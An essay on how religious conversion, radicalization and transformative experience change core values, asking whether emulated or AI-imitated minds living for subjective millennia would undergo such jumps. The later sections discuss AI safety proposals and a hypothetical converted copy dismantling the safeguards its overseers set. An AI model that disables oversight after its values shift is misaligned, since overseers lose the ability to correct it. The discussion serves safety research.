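# Conversion, Radicalization and Transformative Experience: Abrupt Value Change and Very Long Lives

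## What conversion, radicalization and transformative experience have in common

Religious conversion, political radicalization and what philosophers call transformative experiences can all leave a person with very different priorities, seemingly within hours or months, and the person is usually glad of the change afterwards. Psychologists of religion, scholars of extremism and philosophers have mostly studied the three separately.

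The best-known case is Saul of Tarsus, a first-century Pharisee who, as he later wrote to the Galatians, persecuted the early Christians and tried to destroy their church. According to the Book of Acts, he set out for Damascus with authority from the high priest to arrest followers of Jesus. On the road a light blinded him and a voice asked why he was persecuting it. He didn't eat or drink for three days. Then he regained his sight, was baptized, and spent the rest of his life spreading Christianity as the apostle Paul. Most of these details come from Acts, and Paul's own letters describe the experience much more briefly.

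A hypothetical recruit to an extremist movement, similar to many real ones, is a 22-year-old student who cares mainly about his friends, his football team and his degree. Someone takes him to a meeting. A year later he has dropped the degree and most of the friends, spends his evenings working for the movement, and thinks violence against its enemies is justified. If an old friend asks what happened, he describes the change as waking up.

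Becoming a parent is a gentler and far more common case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives it as the paradigm case in the work of the philosopher L. A. Paul. For Paul, a transformative experience teaches people something they could not have known without it and also changes their core preferences. For example, a woman who lived for her work finds that her plans, fears and pleasures now center on her child.

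These people did not all choose what happened to them. *Defining Transformative Experiences* (Chirico, Pizzolante and colleagues, 2022), a review of definitions from several disciplines, describes the philosophers Carel and Kidd's distinction between transformations that people choose and those that life imposes, such as Primo Levi's deportation to a concentration camp. Many parents choose to have a child, but Saul did not choose to be converted. The recruit chose to go to a meeting, which is very different from choosing to become someone who approves of violence.

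### Values, beliefs, membership and behaviour

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to guide many of their choices. A change in values is easy to confuse with a change in what the person believes about the facts, which groups they belong to, or what they do. Any of these can change without the others.

A change in belief can change what people do without changing their values. A donor who learns that a charity wastes its money, and gives to another one instead, still wants what she wanted before. A rough test is whether the person would change back on learning that the new belief was false. If a recruit joined because of a report of a massacre and would leave on learning that it was forged, his values never changed much, but if he would stay anyway, they probably did.

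Membership is tied even more loosely to values. A man may join his wife's church to keep the peace at home without coming to care about anything new, and a woman who has lost her faith may keep attending for the company. Behaviour can also change when values don't. New parents who stop going to concerts because they have no babysitter may like music as much as ever. Extremists may stop their extremist activity but keep all their opinions, which is why researchers have a separate word, disengagement, for stopping the activity. Values can also change while behaviour stays the same, as when a soldier comes to abhor war but quietly serves out his term.

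Saul's conversion is harder to classify than it first appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as more than a change of belief because it altered how he lived and who he was. But a new belief can alter a person's whole life without changing what they care about most. One could argue that Saul wanted to serve God both before and after Damascus, and that he learned on the road whom God had sent. On that reading, his deepest value stayed the same while nearly everything less basic changed. The undoing test would help here, but nobody can run it on Saul now, and it is hard to run even on living people.

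Conversion in the full sense means adopting a religion or comparable worldview together with the identity and way of life that go with it, so it normally brings change of all these kinds at once. Deconversion means giving such a worldview up. Radicalization can mean coming to hold extreme political or religious views, or coming to support or use violence for them. The two don't always occur together, since someone can hold extreme views for forty years without ever using violence.

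The distinctions matter because memberships and acts are easier to count than values. Surveys record which church people attend and courts record who planted a bomb, but researchers have to infer values from such records or from what people report about themselves. In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin found little theory or evidence on how values change. They propose two routes, one automatic and one effortful, so a person could acquire a value without deliberating about it.

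### Jumps and drift

People who worry about values changing usually call it value drift. *Value drift*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as change in the values of an individual or a community. The Alignment Forum's *Value Drift* extends the term to AI systems, whose goals might shift as they learn. It also illustrates the human case with evolving beliefs, but changes in belief are better kept separate from changes in values. Neither definition mentions speed. Because much of the dispute is about speed, it is clearer to reserve "drift" for slow change in values through many small steps.

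A jump is a lasting change in core values that is large compared with the person's ordinary fluctuation and quick compared with the time between such changes. A made-up example shows what each of the three criteria (size, speed and persistence) excludes. Suppose a questionnaire scores how much a man cares about religion from 0 to 10, and his score usually varies by half a point from year to year.

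- He goes from 2 to 9 in three months, is still at 9 ten years later, and has had no comparable change in the twenty years before. That is a jump.
- He gains the same seven points at a third of a point a year, over twenty-one years. That is drift, although he ends up in exactly the same place.
- He gains seven points in three months and is back at 2 by the following summer. That is an episode, and nobody who relied on his old values need worry for long.

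A researcher who measured him only at the start and end of two decades could not tell the first man from the second.

"Short" is relative, which matters for very long lives. A change that takes five years looks slow to someone who expects to live to eighty, but it is abrupt for a mind that undergoes such a change once in five hundred years.

Researchers disagree about whether transformations happen suddenly or gradually. Chirico and colleagues found wide agreement that the effects of transformative experiences are long-lasting and reach into a person's identity and values, but not about how quickly the change happens. One school in clinical psychology describes "quantum change", a breaking point after which the person is irreversibly different. Carel and Kidd hold that a transformation can also be the culmination of many small, ordinary changes. Love can work this way. No single coffee or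 dinner with a new acquaintance transforms a person, but after some decades together they may have preferences and plans that their younger self could not have imagined. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists whether transformation is sudden or gradual as an open question. It is hard to study partly because experimenters can rarely produce a transformation on demand.

### Why a changed person seldom asks to be changed back

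Endorsement is a person's approval of their own values on reflection. An alcoholic who hates the craving does not endorse it, and so may ask for help or pour the alcohol down the sink. Converts, by contrast, endorse their new values. After his conversion, Saul had no wish to become a persecutor again, and few parents want to care as little about their child as they did before it existed.

According to the EA Forum entry, some people who imagine talking to a future self who has moved to the opposite end of the political spectrum would recoil and want to stop the change. The future self would presumably find the younger one naive rather than recoil.

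Abrupt changes in values are hard to correct because correcting a mistake usually depends on someone who still sees it as a mistake, and the person who has changed now approves of the change. Slow change can also end in approval, but someone halfway through it still holds most of their old values and has years to notice where they are heading. An abrupt change may leave only a few weeks. Friends and relatives can still object, though converts and recruits often replace their friends too.

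The change may still be a good one. Christians think Saul was right to approve of what he became, and people do sometimes grow wiser. But someone who has grown wiser and someone who has been indoctrinated by a cult may approve of their changes with equal sincerity. Trauma, by contrast, can change people in ways they hate. They are worse off than contented converts, but they know something has gone wrong and can look for help.

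### Minds that could live for a thousand years

In a human life all this has a natural limit, because people die. Two kinds of artificial mind might not have that limit.

An emulation is a mind produced by running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. A trained imitation is a machine-learning model trained to act as a human would. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish the two by what produces their behaviour. An emulation reproduces the causal workings of the original brain at a chosen level of detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary matches only the person's output. If a user asks it about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

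Emulated people do not exist. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains, but as of Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, no method could record individual spikes from more than nine-tenths of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Imitations are more feasible, since language models already reproduce a person's style and opinions from text.

Either kind of mind could run faster than a brain. Subjective time is time as a mind experiences it, and it differs from calendar time whenever the mind runs faster or slower than a human one. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human one lives a thousand years in one calendar year, and an eighty-year life in about twenty-nine days. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) pictures an economy staffed almost entirely by emulations and takes a thousand times human speed as typical for them.

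A company might depend on an emulated manager, or a government might ask an emulated philosopher to spend ten thousand subjective years on a hard question and answer it within a decade. Either would have picked the original person for her judgement and decency. At that speed, if they check on her once a calendar month, about eighty-three subjective years pass between visits, which is longer than most people live. A better copy wouldn't prevent conversion, since a perfectly faithful emulation of a woman who could have converted at sixty can convert too. Hanson assumes that engineers could make only a limited set of useful tweaks to an emulated mind, so they might be unable to remove that capacity.

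Some researchers would rest the safety of advanced AI on minds of this sort. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a proposal for building safe AI, relies on a model trained to imitate a particular person. One participant in the discussion of that proposal argues that a powerful model of oneself would serve one's values far better than a powerful alien system would. The same participant doubts that even one person's values always settle into a single equilibrium, and suspects that it depends on the surroundings. The essay *3. Uploading* notes that uploads, its word for emulated people, would not automatically share the aims of humanity or of one another, because humans do not. The choice of whom to copy therefore matters a great deal, and the benefit of a good choice lasts only while the copy keeps that person's values.

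Emulation offers a safeguard that Saul's friends lacked. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive a copy of themselves every five subjective minutes. An overseer could therefore restart a copy from before the change and ask what she thinks of her later self. She might well object, and the overseer would still have to decide which of the two to believe.

In a 2016 review of Hanson's book for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a small risk of war with biological humans in each generation of emulations adds up to a very high risk in each human generation, because emulations live through years in a single day. The same reasoning would apply to conversion if the risk does not fall as a mind grows older. Caplan thought the risk of conflict would, if anything, rise. Whether the risk of conversion persists with age is one of the main points of dispute.

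### Three rival views

The jump view is that core values can change abruptly and lastingly at any age, so each year of life carries some chance of such a change. If so, a mind that lives for a thousand years is much more likely to undergo one than a mind that lives for eighty, and a model of drift fitted to years without abrupt changes will leave out most of that risk.

On the gradual view, a change that seems sudden has usually been under way for years before someone notices it. If so, close observers could anticipate most changes, and a good model of drift would already cover them.

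According to the settling view, values change a good deal in youth and then stay near a set point, returning to it after a disturbance. If so, the chance of an abrupt change in any given year falls with age, and a very long life mostly adds centuries in which values change little.

Hanson holds something close to the settling view. He predicts that emulated minds will grow inflexible and have to retire within a few subjective centuries. But his claim is about their ability to compete with younger minds, and a mind could become worse at new work while remaining open to a new faith.

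The views can be mixed. Values might jump, for instance, but only before the age of thirty. So it helps to take the disagreement as five separate questions:

1. Do values jump at all, or do people only notice late? This divides the jump view from the gradual one.
2. How long do the changes last? If most converts are back near their old values within a few years, even dramatic conversions add little to the long-run risk.
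3. Does the risk persist with age? What counts is the hazard rate, the chance per year of a jump among those who have not yet had one, and whether it levels off above zero or keeps falling.
4. What does endorsement prove? If a person's later approval shows that a change was an improvement, some jumps are nothing to guard against. If it shows only that the change was thorough, approval is no comfort.
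5. Does the human evidence carry over? Nobody has lived much past 120, so any figure for the fifth century of a life is an extrapolation. An emulation might at least inherit the human tendencies along with the brain. A diary kept through ten uneventful years has no conversion in it, and a model trained on that diary might never convert, or might do so for reasons that would never have moved its author.

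## The case that values can jump and that the risk grows with time

Supporters of the jump view can draw on more than a century of work by psychologists and philosophers on abrupt changes in values. Hardly any of these writers had very long lives in mind, so anyone arguing that the risk grows with time has to piece the argument together from their work.

### James on sudden conversion

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, collected first-hand accounts of conversion in *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, his lectures of 1901 and 1902. One came from an Oxford graduate, a clergyman's son, who had spent years earning money from journalism and spending it on drink. He dated his conversion to three o'clock in the afternoon of 13 July 1886, in his bedroom. He said he was in perfect health, had not drunk for nearly a month and was not thinking about God. Another account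 came from S. H. Hadley, a homeless alcoholic in New York who had pawned or sold everything he owned. He knelt with other drinkers at a mission and asked Jesus for help. He reported that he never wanted a drink again, and he went on to work rescuing other alcoholics.

James explained conversion by supposing that a person's aims form fairly separate groups, one of which usually directs the person's life. A president on a camping trip drops his official habits and worries so completely that people who knew him only in office might not recognize him. Nobody calls him transformed, because he goes back to work, but if he never did, he would be a different man for all practical purposes. James called the ruling group of ideas the habitual centre of a person's energy. In a conversion, religious ideas move from the edge of someone's mind to that centre and stay there, so a convert need not learn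 any new fact. The Oxford graduate had presumably heard Christian doctrine throughout his childhood, and what changed in 1886 was how much he cared about it.

James borrowed the psychologist Edwin Starbuck's distinction between two kinds of conversion. In volitional conversion, people build new moral and spiritual habits piece by piece, usually gradually, though with spurts. In conversion by self-surrender, they struggle and give up, and the change then comes by itself. James compared this to trying to recall a forgotten name, which often comes to mind half an hour after one stops trying. He did not think the two kinds were very different, since even volitional converts usually cannot take the last step by effort.

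James thought that a change the person isn't producing comes from a new centre developing outside their awareness. Experiences leave motives that the person does not notice, and these grow until they are strong enough to take over. Meanwhile the old way of life may continue out of habit, like a building with rotten supports, until some shock brings it down. So a sudden change needs no equally large sudden cause, and friends who watch only what someone says and does could see nothing unusual until very late.

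The evidence for this hidden ripening was thin. Much of it came from hypnotized people and patients with hysteria, and James admitted that the material was limited and partly eccentric. The psychologist George Coe studied 77 converts and would-be converts. Those who reported a striking transformation were more likely to have had odd impulses, religious dreams and hallucinations on the edge of sleep, and most of them responded passively to hypnotic suggestion. If that is right, some people are much more liable to sudden conversion than others, and an overseer choosing whom to copy could look for someone resistant. James agreed that some people may never be able to convert, but he thought that even those who seemed least capable of it might change late in life.

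People who report a sudden conversion may be describing what they were taught to expect. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, questioned 652 members of his society in London, and every one told him that deliverance from sin had come in an instant. Methodists taught that salvation required a crisis of this kind, so his members knew what a proper conversion was supposed to be like. James knew that imitation shapes ordinary conversions, so he preferred isolated adult cases.

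James had figures from Starbuck on whether conversions last, drawn from a hundred evangelical church members. Some backsliding was reported by 93 percent of the women and 77 percent of the men, but in most cases only their enthusiasm had faded, and just six people had changed their faith. Six in a hundred is likely too low, because a sample of church members probably misses many who left for good. Studies that follow converts over years are a better guide. James's most striking cases did last. Ratisbonne, a Frenchman who converted within minutes, gave up his plans to marry, became a priest and remained one until he died.

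James's material is weaker evidence that the risk persists with age. Starbuck found that ordinary conversions in evangelical circles usually happened between fourteen and seventeen, and James accepted that these were a normal part of adolescence. But the Oxford graduate was about thirty-three. A Mr. Bradley, who believed he had fully converted at fourteen, had a far more overwhelming experience nine years later. James took this as a sign that a character may have further, unsuspected layers. Such cases show that adults' values can jump and that one conversion does not rule out another upheaval. They don't show how often this happens, because James chose them for being remarkable.

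### Opting, converting and drifting

Most of James's sudden converts felt that the change had happened to them, but people can also choose a change this large. In *Opting* (1985), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that standard decision theory works for middle-sized decisions, much as Newton's physics works for middle-sized objects, and that very big personal decisions need separate treatment. She distinguished opting, converting and drifting.

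In Ullmann-Margalit's sense, a person opts when a decision meets four conditions. The decision is likely to transform their core beliefs and desires. They cannot undo it, or undoing it would take too great a sacrifice. They know both facts when they decide. Afterwards, they continue to judge how their life has gone by comparing it with the option they rejected. Her examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, and the biblical Ruth, who followed her mother-in-law to a foreign country.

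Converting involves a change as large and as hard to reverse as opting does, but the convert does not feel that there is a decision to make, because there seems to be no alternative. Afterwards the convert usually regards the old life as wrong or wicked, whereas someone who opted may still respect the option they rejected. A formal change of religion is not enough to count as converting. Gustav Mahler became a Christian to remove an obstacle to his career, which Ullmann-Margalit counts as an ordinary decision or perhaps a case of opting.

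In Ullmann-Margalit's sense, people drift when they make a series of small decisions and realize only later that these set the course of their lives. She cites reports by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann that people get into marriages, careers and even lives of crime this way. Drifting of this kind is a way of deciding that often goes with value drift, but a person might also enter a new social setting by many small steps and then change values there all at once.

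Observers may not be able to tell these cases apart, because they differ largely in how the person sees the situation. Ullmann-Margalit suspected that Tolstoy, who went to live as a peasant, was a convert. She also speculated that people find pure opting so hard to face that they sometimes make one alternative look inevitable, so that a choice feels like a conversion. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, sees a similar confusion when people take life-changing advice from AI systems. Someone who accepts the career that a system ranks highest appears to have opted, but may have drifted into it without examining why it looked sensible.

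A decision can be impossible to undo for more than one reason. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, the psychologist Shahar Hechtlinger includes whistleblowing among decisions that put a person at a point of no return. A whistleblower cannot take back her report, but her values may not have changed. In Ullmann-Margalit's cases, a change in the person's own desires is also an obstacle to going back. In *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of her essay, she mentions a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring parents. He had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy about it.

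This matters for prediction as well as regret. Ullmann-Margalit uses the term "rationality base" for the beliefs and desires a person reasons from. *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, illustrates the idea with a weekly shopping list. Prices and the shopper's bank balance may change, but she can adjust the list because her tastes are fairly stable. But if she is deciding whether to become a person with quite different tastes and habits, she has to weigh the options using the preferences that the choice would replace.

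When a person revises one belief, decision theorists can use a formula to calculate the new strength of the person's other beliefs from the old. Ullmann-Margalit argued that a big decision changes too much at once for this to work, including how the person assigns value to things. She compared the change to suddenly seeing an ambiguous picture differently. If she is right, a forecast that extrapolates from a person's present values will fail when the person makes such a decision. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein likewise holds that these decisions, called "opting," challenge decision theory because preferences and values don't stay constant.

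The philosopher Ruth Chang disagrees about the consequences for rationality, arguing in *Transformative Choices* that standard approaches to rational choice face no special difficulty when an event after the choice transforms a person. But even if people can choose rationally beforehand, their values may still jump, and those who relied on the old values still lose something.

As a precaution, Ullmann-Margalit suggested breaking a big decision into small, reversible steps. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post. But people also drift by small steps, and each step may be easy to reverse while the person slowly loses the wish to reverse it.

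She thought that a person could easily live a whole life without ever having to opt. That is some comfort to someone who lives to eighty. A mind that lived for a thousand years would presumably face more such choices, unless it arranged its life to avoid them.

### How slow pressure can cause an abrupt change

James could not say why a change that had ripened for years broke through on a particular day. Psychologists have since borrowed a possible answer from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how smooth changes in conditions produce abrupt changes in behaviour. Van der Maas's textbook *Complex systems research in Psychology* gives the physical example of water, which changes little when heated from 10 to 80 degrees Celsius but boils at 100. Its psychological examples include falling in love, relapse into addiction and radicalization.

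Van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt (2003), in *Sudden Transitions in Attitudes*, applied a model called the cusp to political attitudes. In their version, a person's attitude depends on the information that reaches them and on their involvement, which is roughly how much the issue matters to them. A simple form of the cusp model is

dx/dt = a + bx − x³

Here x is the attitude, negative if the person is against something and positive if they are for it. The pressure a comes from information and experience, and b is involvement. The left-hand side is how fast the attitude changes, so the attitude stops changing when the right-hand side is zero.

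When b is zero, each level of pressure has one resting point, and the attitude follows the pressure smoothly. When b is 3 and a is between −2 and 2, there are two stable resting points, one low and one high, with an unstable point between them.

Suppose a student who cares a great deal about politics starts out opposed to a radical movement. With no pressure either way (a = 0), his attitude rests at about −1.73. New friends, books and grievances slowly raise a. At a = 1 his attitude is at −1.53, and at a = 1.9 it is still at −1.18, so an observer would say he had softened a little. At a = 2 the low resting point, by now at −1, disappears, and his attitude jumps to the only one left, at 2.

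If his friends then lose interest and the pressure falls back to zero, his attitude stays on the high branch, at about 1.73. It drops to the low branch only when the pressure reaches −2, jumping from 1 to −2. Mathematicians call this dependence on the past hysteresis. Under the same conditions, one person can be firmly for the movement and another firmly against it because of what happened to them earlier. Removing the influence that converted someone may therefore not be enough to undo the conversion.

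Greater involvement makes the leap harder to cause and larger. With b = 12, the student would hold out until a = 16 and then leap from −2 to 4. *Unfreezing attitudes*, which discusses a related model, draws the same contrast. New information gradually shifts the opinions of people who are not very involved, while highly involved people hold more discrete opinions and need more information to change. *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2017) offers a possible reason. It treats an attitude as a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviour that affect one another. In a tightly connected network, the other elements would keep any single one from changing. By the same logic, once enough of them had changed, they would cause the rest to change too.

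Strong commitment therefore does not fully protect a person against abrupt value change. A devoted person may resist for decades and appear stable, yet still be at risk of a larger change than a less committed person.

The same equation shows whether warning signs would appear before a jump. The table gives results for b = 3 on the low branch. The third column is the smallest sudden push in attitude that would trigger the jump immediately, and the fourth is how long a small disturbance takes to fade, compared with a = 0.

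| Pressure (a) | Resting attitude | Push needed to tip | Time to recover |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.18 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | −1.18 | 0.37 | 5.2 |
| 1.99 | −1.06 | 0.12 | 17 |

People close to the tipping point, then, should take much longer to get over small upsets, and their attitudes should fluctuate more. This is called critical slowing down. A friend might notice that an upsetting conversation now unsettles the student for two weeks, when he would once have forgotten it by the evening.

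Someone who measures the student once a year could miss this warning, though, because most of the slowing in the table occurs in the last tenth of the increase from a = 0 to a = 2. In the model, there may also be no warning when a large shock hits a person who is still far from the edge. Asking people often enough to detect the slowing might itself draw their attention to the issue and raise their involvement.

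Pressure and shock can also work together. Chirico and colleagues describe a neurobiological theory that acute stress during a long crisis can trigger a brief "pivotal mental state" in which the brain is unusually changeable. In the cusp model, the long crisis would move the person towards the edge and the acute stress would push them over.

Van der Maas and colleagues tested the cusp model in two ways. They looked for what catastrophe theorists call flags, which are typical signs of such a system, and they fitted a version of the model with random variation directly to large data sets on political attitudes. The results supported the model, but they warned that involvement might be correlated with attitude and called for better measures of both involvement and information. The correlation matters because extreme opinions may make people more involved, as well as involvement making their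 opinions more extreme. According to *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor* (2025), nobody had yet systematically studied the assumed link between involvement and extreme attitudes.

Fitting the model to a population also doesn't show that individuals jump. If a survey finds many people at two extremes and few in the middle, they may have jumped from one extreme to the other, or they may have held their current views since childhood. People's accounts of their own pasts are only partial evidence of jumps. In one survey that covered morality, religion, politics and several other areas of life, sudden transformations were surprisingly widespread, and larger ones were associated with changes in people's social networks. But the respondents were relying on memory, which can make a slow change seem sudden.

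An attitude to one issue is also much narrower than a core value, and narrow changes may be sudden even when the broader change is slow. In his early research, van der Maas used the cusp to study how children learn that rolling a ball of clay into a sausage doesn't change its weight. Children seem to master any one task of this kind quite suddenly, but two years can pass between mastering it for number and for volume. A person's values might change in the same way, with one commitment flipping at a time, so that the whole transformation takes years. In *Cascading transitions in psych-social systems*, van der Maas writes that researchers still lack explanatory mathematical models of tipping points such as radicalization. The cusp shows that slow pressure could change values abruptly, and the political data make this more plausible, but nobody has shown that core values follow the equation.

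Even if they do, the passage of time alone changes nothing in the model. If *a* stays at 1 and there are no shocks, the student would still oppose the movement after a thousand years. Time adds risk only if pressure builds or shocks keep coming. Ordinary human lives contain plenty of both, including bereavements, new friends, failures and books. Whether a very long artificial life would contain them depends partly on who designs its surroundings.

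### Ten thousand years to think

Some proposals for safe AI would hand important decisions to an idealized version of a person, for example by doing whatever a copy of that person would conclude after ten thousand years of thought. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that "more thinking" can mean either solving a specific problem or changing one's own values. He thought it much safer to ask ten copies to spend a subjective week each on ten theorems, and to return a proof or a counterexample, than to let one copy reflect on morality for ten thousand years. He suggested judging the cases in between by how long the copy thinks, what kind of problem it works on and how much it can send back.

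Armstrong worried about value drift in general. Sudden jumps make the problem worse, because an overseer who tracks slow changes in the copy's values may not get the chance to stop it before they change too much.

He also thought that people take such plans too lightly because they involve a simulation. If someone proposed to lock AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years and then adopt whatever they came up with, everyone would see the flaws. The researchers would lose the colleagues, critics and surrounding culture that keep their moral views grounded, and a simulation might be a much stranger environment than the house.

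One reply in the discussion was that nobody needs to solve this in advance. The copy could spend its first few years working out how to guard against value change and the rest on the original question. This reply has merit, because if the danger is spread evenly over the ten thousand years, the copy would face only one two-thousandth of it during five years of preparation. The copy would also have far more time to work on the problem than its designers do.

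The same respondent saw isolation as a more urgent problem, because a person who thinks alone for even a few years would probably go crazy. The designers would therefore need to set up a group of simulated people whose relationships stayed healthy, and get this at least roughly right before the copies could help. But one convert among the copies might lead others to convert if, as van der Maas argues, many important transitions cascade, with one triggering another.

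Armstrong answered that he would expect to fail if he tried to protect himself from value drift with only the resources inside the simulation, though social dynamics might help. He had found problems in such schemes that others had not expected, and he thought the most important dangers would be ones nobody foresaw.

If values can jump, it matters who controls the safeguards against such changes. Suppose the copy builds a safeguard in year five and converts in year three thousand. She now regards her old values as blind or wicked, so she has every reason to dismantle the safeguard if she can. It would have to be something she could not remove, or that other people controlled. But a safeguard that strong might also prevent her from correcting real mistakes in her original values, and the chance to correct them was one of the reasons for letting her think so long.

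Another participant asked what the alternative was, since deciding after less thought is risky too. He proposed running many slightly different copies for periods from a week to ten thousand years and checking how much their answers agreed before looking at the answers themselves. That would be a useful test for random jumps in values, since the copies would be unlikely to all convert to the same thing. It would work less well if the simulation put the same pressure on every copy, because they might then all agree on the same wrong answer.

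### The argument in premises

Put together, the case for a growing risk runs as follows.

1. Some adults undergo abrupt, lasting changes in their core values. *Empirical.* James's cases support it, although they rest on the converts' own reports.
2. For a mind that goes on meeting new pressures and shocks, the yearly chance of such a change stays above some fixed level, however old the mind becomes. *Empirical.* This is the weakest premise so far, since Starbuck's ordinary converts were mostly teenagers.
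3. If the yearly chance never falls below a fixed level above zero, the chance of at least one jump approaches certainty as life grows longer. *Mathematical.*
4. A model fitted only to years of gradual change will leave most of this risk out. *Partly empirical.* It fails if jumps reliably show themselves beforehand in the kind of data that the model uses.
5. After a jump, people usually approve of their new values and do not try to reverse the change. *Empirical.*
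6. An emulation or a trained imitation would share these human tendencies. *Empirical*, but nobody can yet test it on an emulated person.
7. Some of the jumps would be bad, at least for those who were relying on the original values. *A judgement of value*, which depends on how much a person's later approval should count.

If all seven hold, a mind that lives for centuries of subjective time will very probably come to value something quite different at some point. Those who depend on it may get little warning of the change, and it will probably not want to change back.

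## The case that conversion is gradual change noticed late

Many researchers think Saul's conversion is a poor guide to how most people change. James had already suggested that new motives can grow unnoticed for years before a sudden conversion. Later sociologists and psychologists argued that this slow growth is most of the conversion, that an observer could see much of it, and that the convert often takes an active part in it.

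### From passive converts to seekers

The early psychologists of religion treated Paul's sudden conversion on the road to Damascus as the standard case. According to *Religious conversion and self transformation* (Stout and Dein, 2013), they concentrated on adolescents, Protestants and sudden changes, and looked for causes inside the individual. The convert in this older work was almost an object, acted on by outside or inner forces, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. From the early 1960s, sociologists who went to meetings of new religious movements and interviewed members described people searching for meaning, weighing what they heard and deciding how far to get involved. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) call this view a contemporary paradigm, which stresses a gradual, rational and active search.

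Stout and Dein interviewed eleven members of an evangelical Church of England congregation in London, all of whom said they had been born again. Most had grown up with vaguely Christian beliefs and described slowly deciding to live by them. One man in his forties said his faith had always been there, dormant. A few people could name the moment it happened, but for each of them it followed a period of searching. One woman dated hers to around February 2002 and called it the culmination of several months of searching, if not a year or two. Another woman fell to the floor laughing when a preacher approached her at a Christian centre, yet she described her conversion as gradual.

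Eleven people can't show how common gradual conversion is, especially as the researchers recruited them through one home group and its members' contacts. The church may also have influenced what they said. It didn't teach directly about conversion or hold public displays of it, but it encouraged newcomers to explore their faith in courses and discussion groups. Wesley's Methodists expected deliverance to come in an instant, and all 652 reported that it had. Members of a church that expects a long exploration may be just as likely to report one.

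### Friends before doctrine

The best-known account of gradual conversion comes from two sociologists who studied a small Christian sect on the American West Coast. Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, disguised the group, but it was the early American branch of what became known as the Unification Church. Its members expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. By mid-1963 it had 21 converts, and Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of them. All 15 met seven conditions:

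1. They felt an acute and lasting tension between their lives and what they wanted their lives to be.
2. They tended to understand problems in religious terms, rather than psychiatric or political ones.
3. They had found the ordinary churches inadequate and thought of themselves as religious seekers.
4. They met the group at a turning point, such as a failed exam, a bankruptcy or a move to a new town.
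5. They had a close bond with a member, or formed one.
6. They had few close ties outside the group, or none that held them back.
7. They spent time with committed members every day.

Lofland and Stark compared the conditions to a funnel, since each one reduced the number of people who might convert. The first six were enough to make someone profess the group's beliefs sincerely, but only people who also met the seventh gave the group their time, money and labour.

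One of the first converts, whom Lofland and Stark call Elmer, was friends with a workmate, Merwin, whose wife Alice was friends with a neighbour, Bertha. Bertha was the first of the four to take up the teachings of a Korean missionary, "Miss Lee", and the others followed. People usually formed such bonds while they still found the doctrine doubtful or even bizarre. Lofland and Stark concluded that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." A graduate student they call Lester still had intellectual doubts some weeks after turning his life over to Miss Lee.

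Bertha, Elmer and the others professed belief many months before they committed themselves fully, and did so only after Miss Lee moved into Merwin and Alice's house. Full commitment took most converts a few more weeks or months, and some a year or more. One woman resisted moving into the communal house for eleven months, then went from lukewarm belief to total dedication within two months of moving in. She later returned to Germany as a missionary. Her recruitment was slow, but the largest change in her commitment was fast, so her case also gives some support to the jump view.

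The study also suggests why families notice so late. Most converts had nobody outside the group close enough to realize they were converting. A German immigrant who was strongly attached to his mother wrote to her about his new faith only months after he had firmly accepted it, so it must have seemed sudden to her. Conversion was much less certain when an outsider was both close and present. A newly married student rushed in one night before a prayer meeting and announced in tears that he was leaving for his wife's sake, although he still thought the message was probably true. It took him months to stop believing it.

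Lofland and Stark began observing the group in early 1962, after the first converts had joined, so they reconstructed those cases from interviews with the converts and people who knew them. They warned that a model based on one small group might not apply elsewhere. In *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, Greil and Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies from various groups. Of the model's conditions, only close bonds and intensive interaction with members seemed indispensable. Both usually develop after a person has met the group. If they are right, conversion still takes time, but it need not begin with years of tension and searching.

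### How much happens before the first meeting

Rambo (1989), in *Conversion*, adapted Lofland and Stark's account into a more general seven-stage model. A person lives in a certain context, and a crisis unsettles them. They go on a quest for something better and encounter someone who offers it. Then comes a period of interaction with the group, followed by a commitment, often through a ritual or public testimony, and finally the consequences. Rambo did not think the stages always occur in this order, and he expected people to move back and forth between them. He noted Gerlach and Hine's suggestion that the encounter comes first, because people lack the words to express their dissatisfaction until then.

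Rambo's model is a useful list of what to look for, but it isn't evidence that conversion is gradual, because he openly assumes that conversion is a process rather than a single event.

In a later ethnography, a researcher set out to observe Rambo's stages in practice by taking part every week for eighteen months in a new spiritualist group. Members sat in a candle-lit room and tried to let the dead speak through them. A colleague outside the group questioned the researcher's interpretations. The five other members had joined after seeing newspaper advertisements or hearing about the group from friends. They arrived discontented with politics, materialism and their own relationships, and convinced that there must be more to life. Judging by the histories they gave, they had been discontented and searching many times before without changing their beliefs, and meeting the group's leader made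 the difference this time.

Two of the five converted, two accepted parts of the teaching, and one left unconverted. The two who converted had started with the beliefs closest to the group's. The researchers therefore concluded that the difficult part of conversion happens before anyone from the movement arrives.

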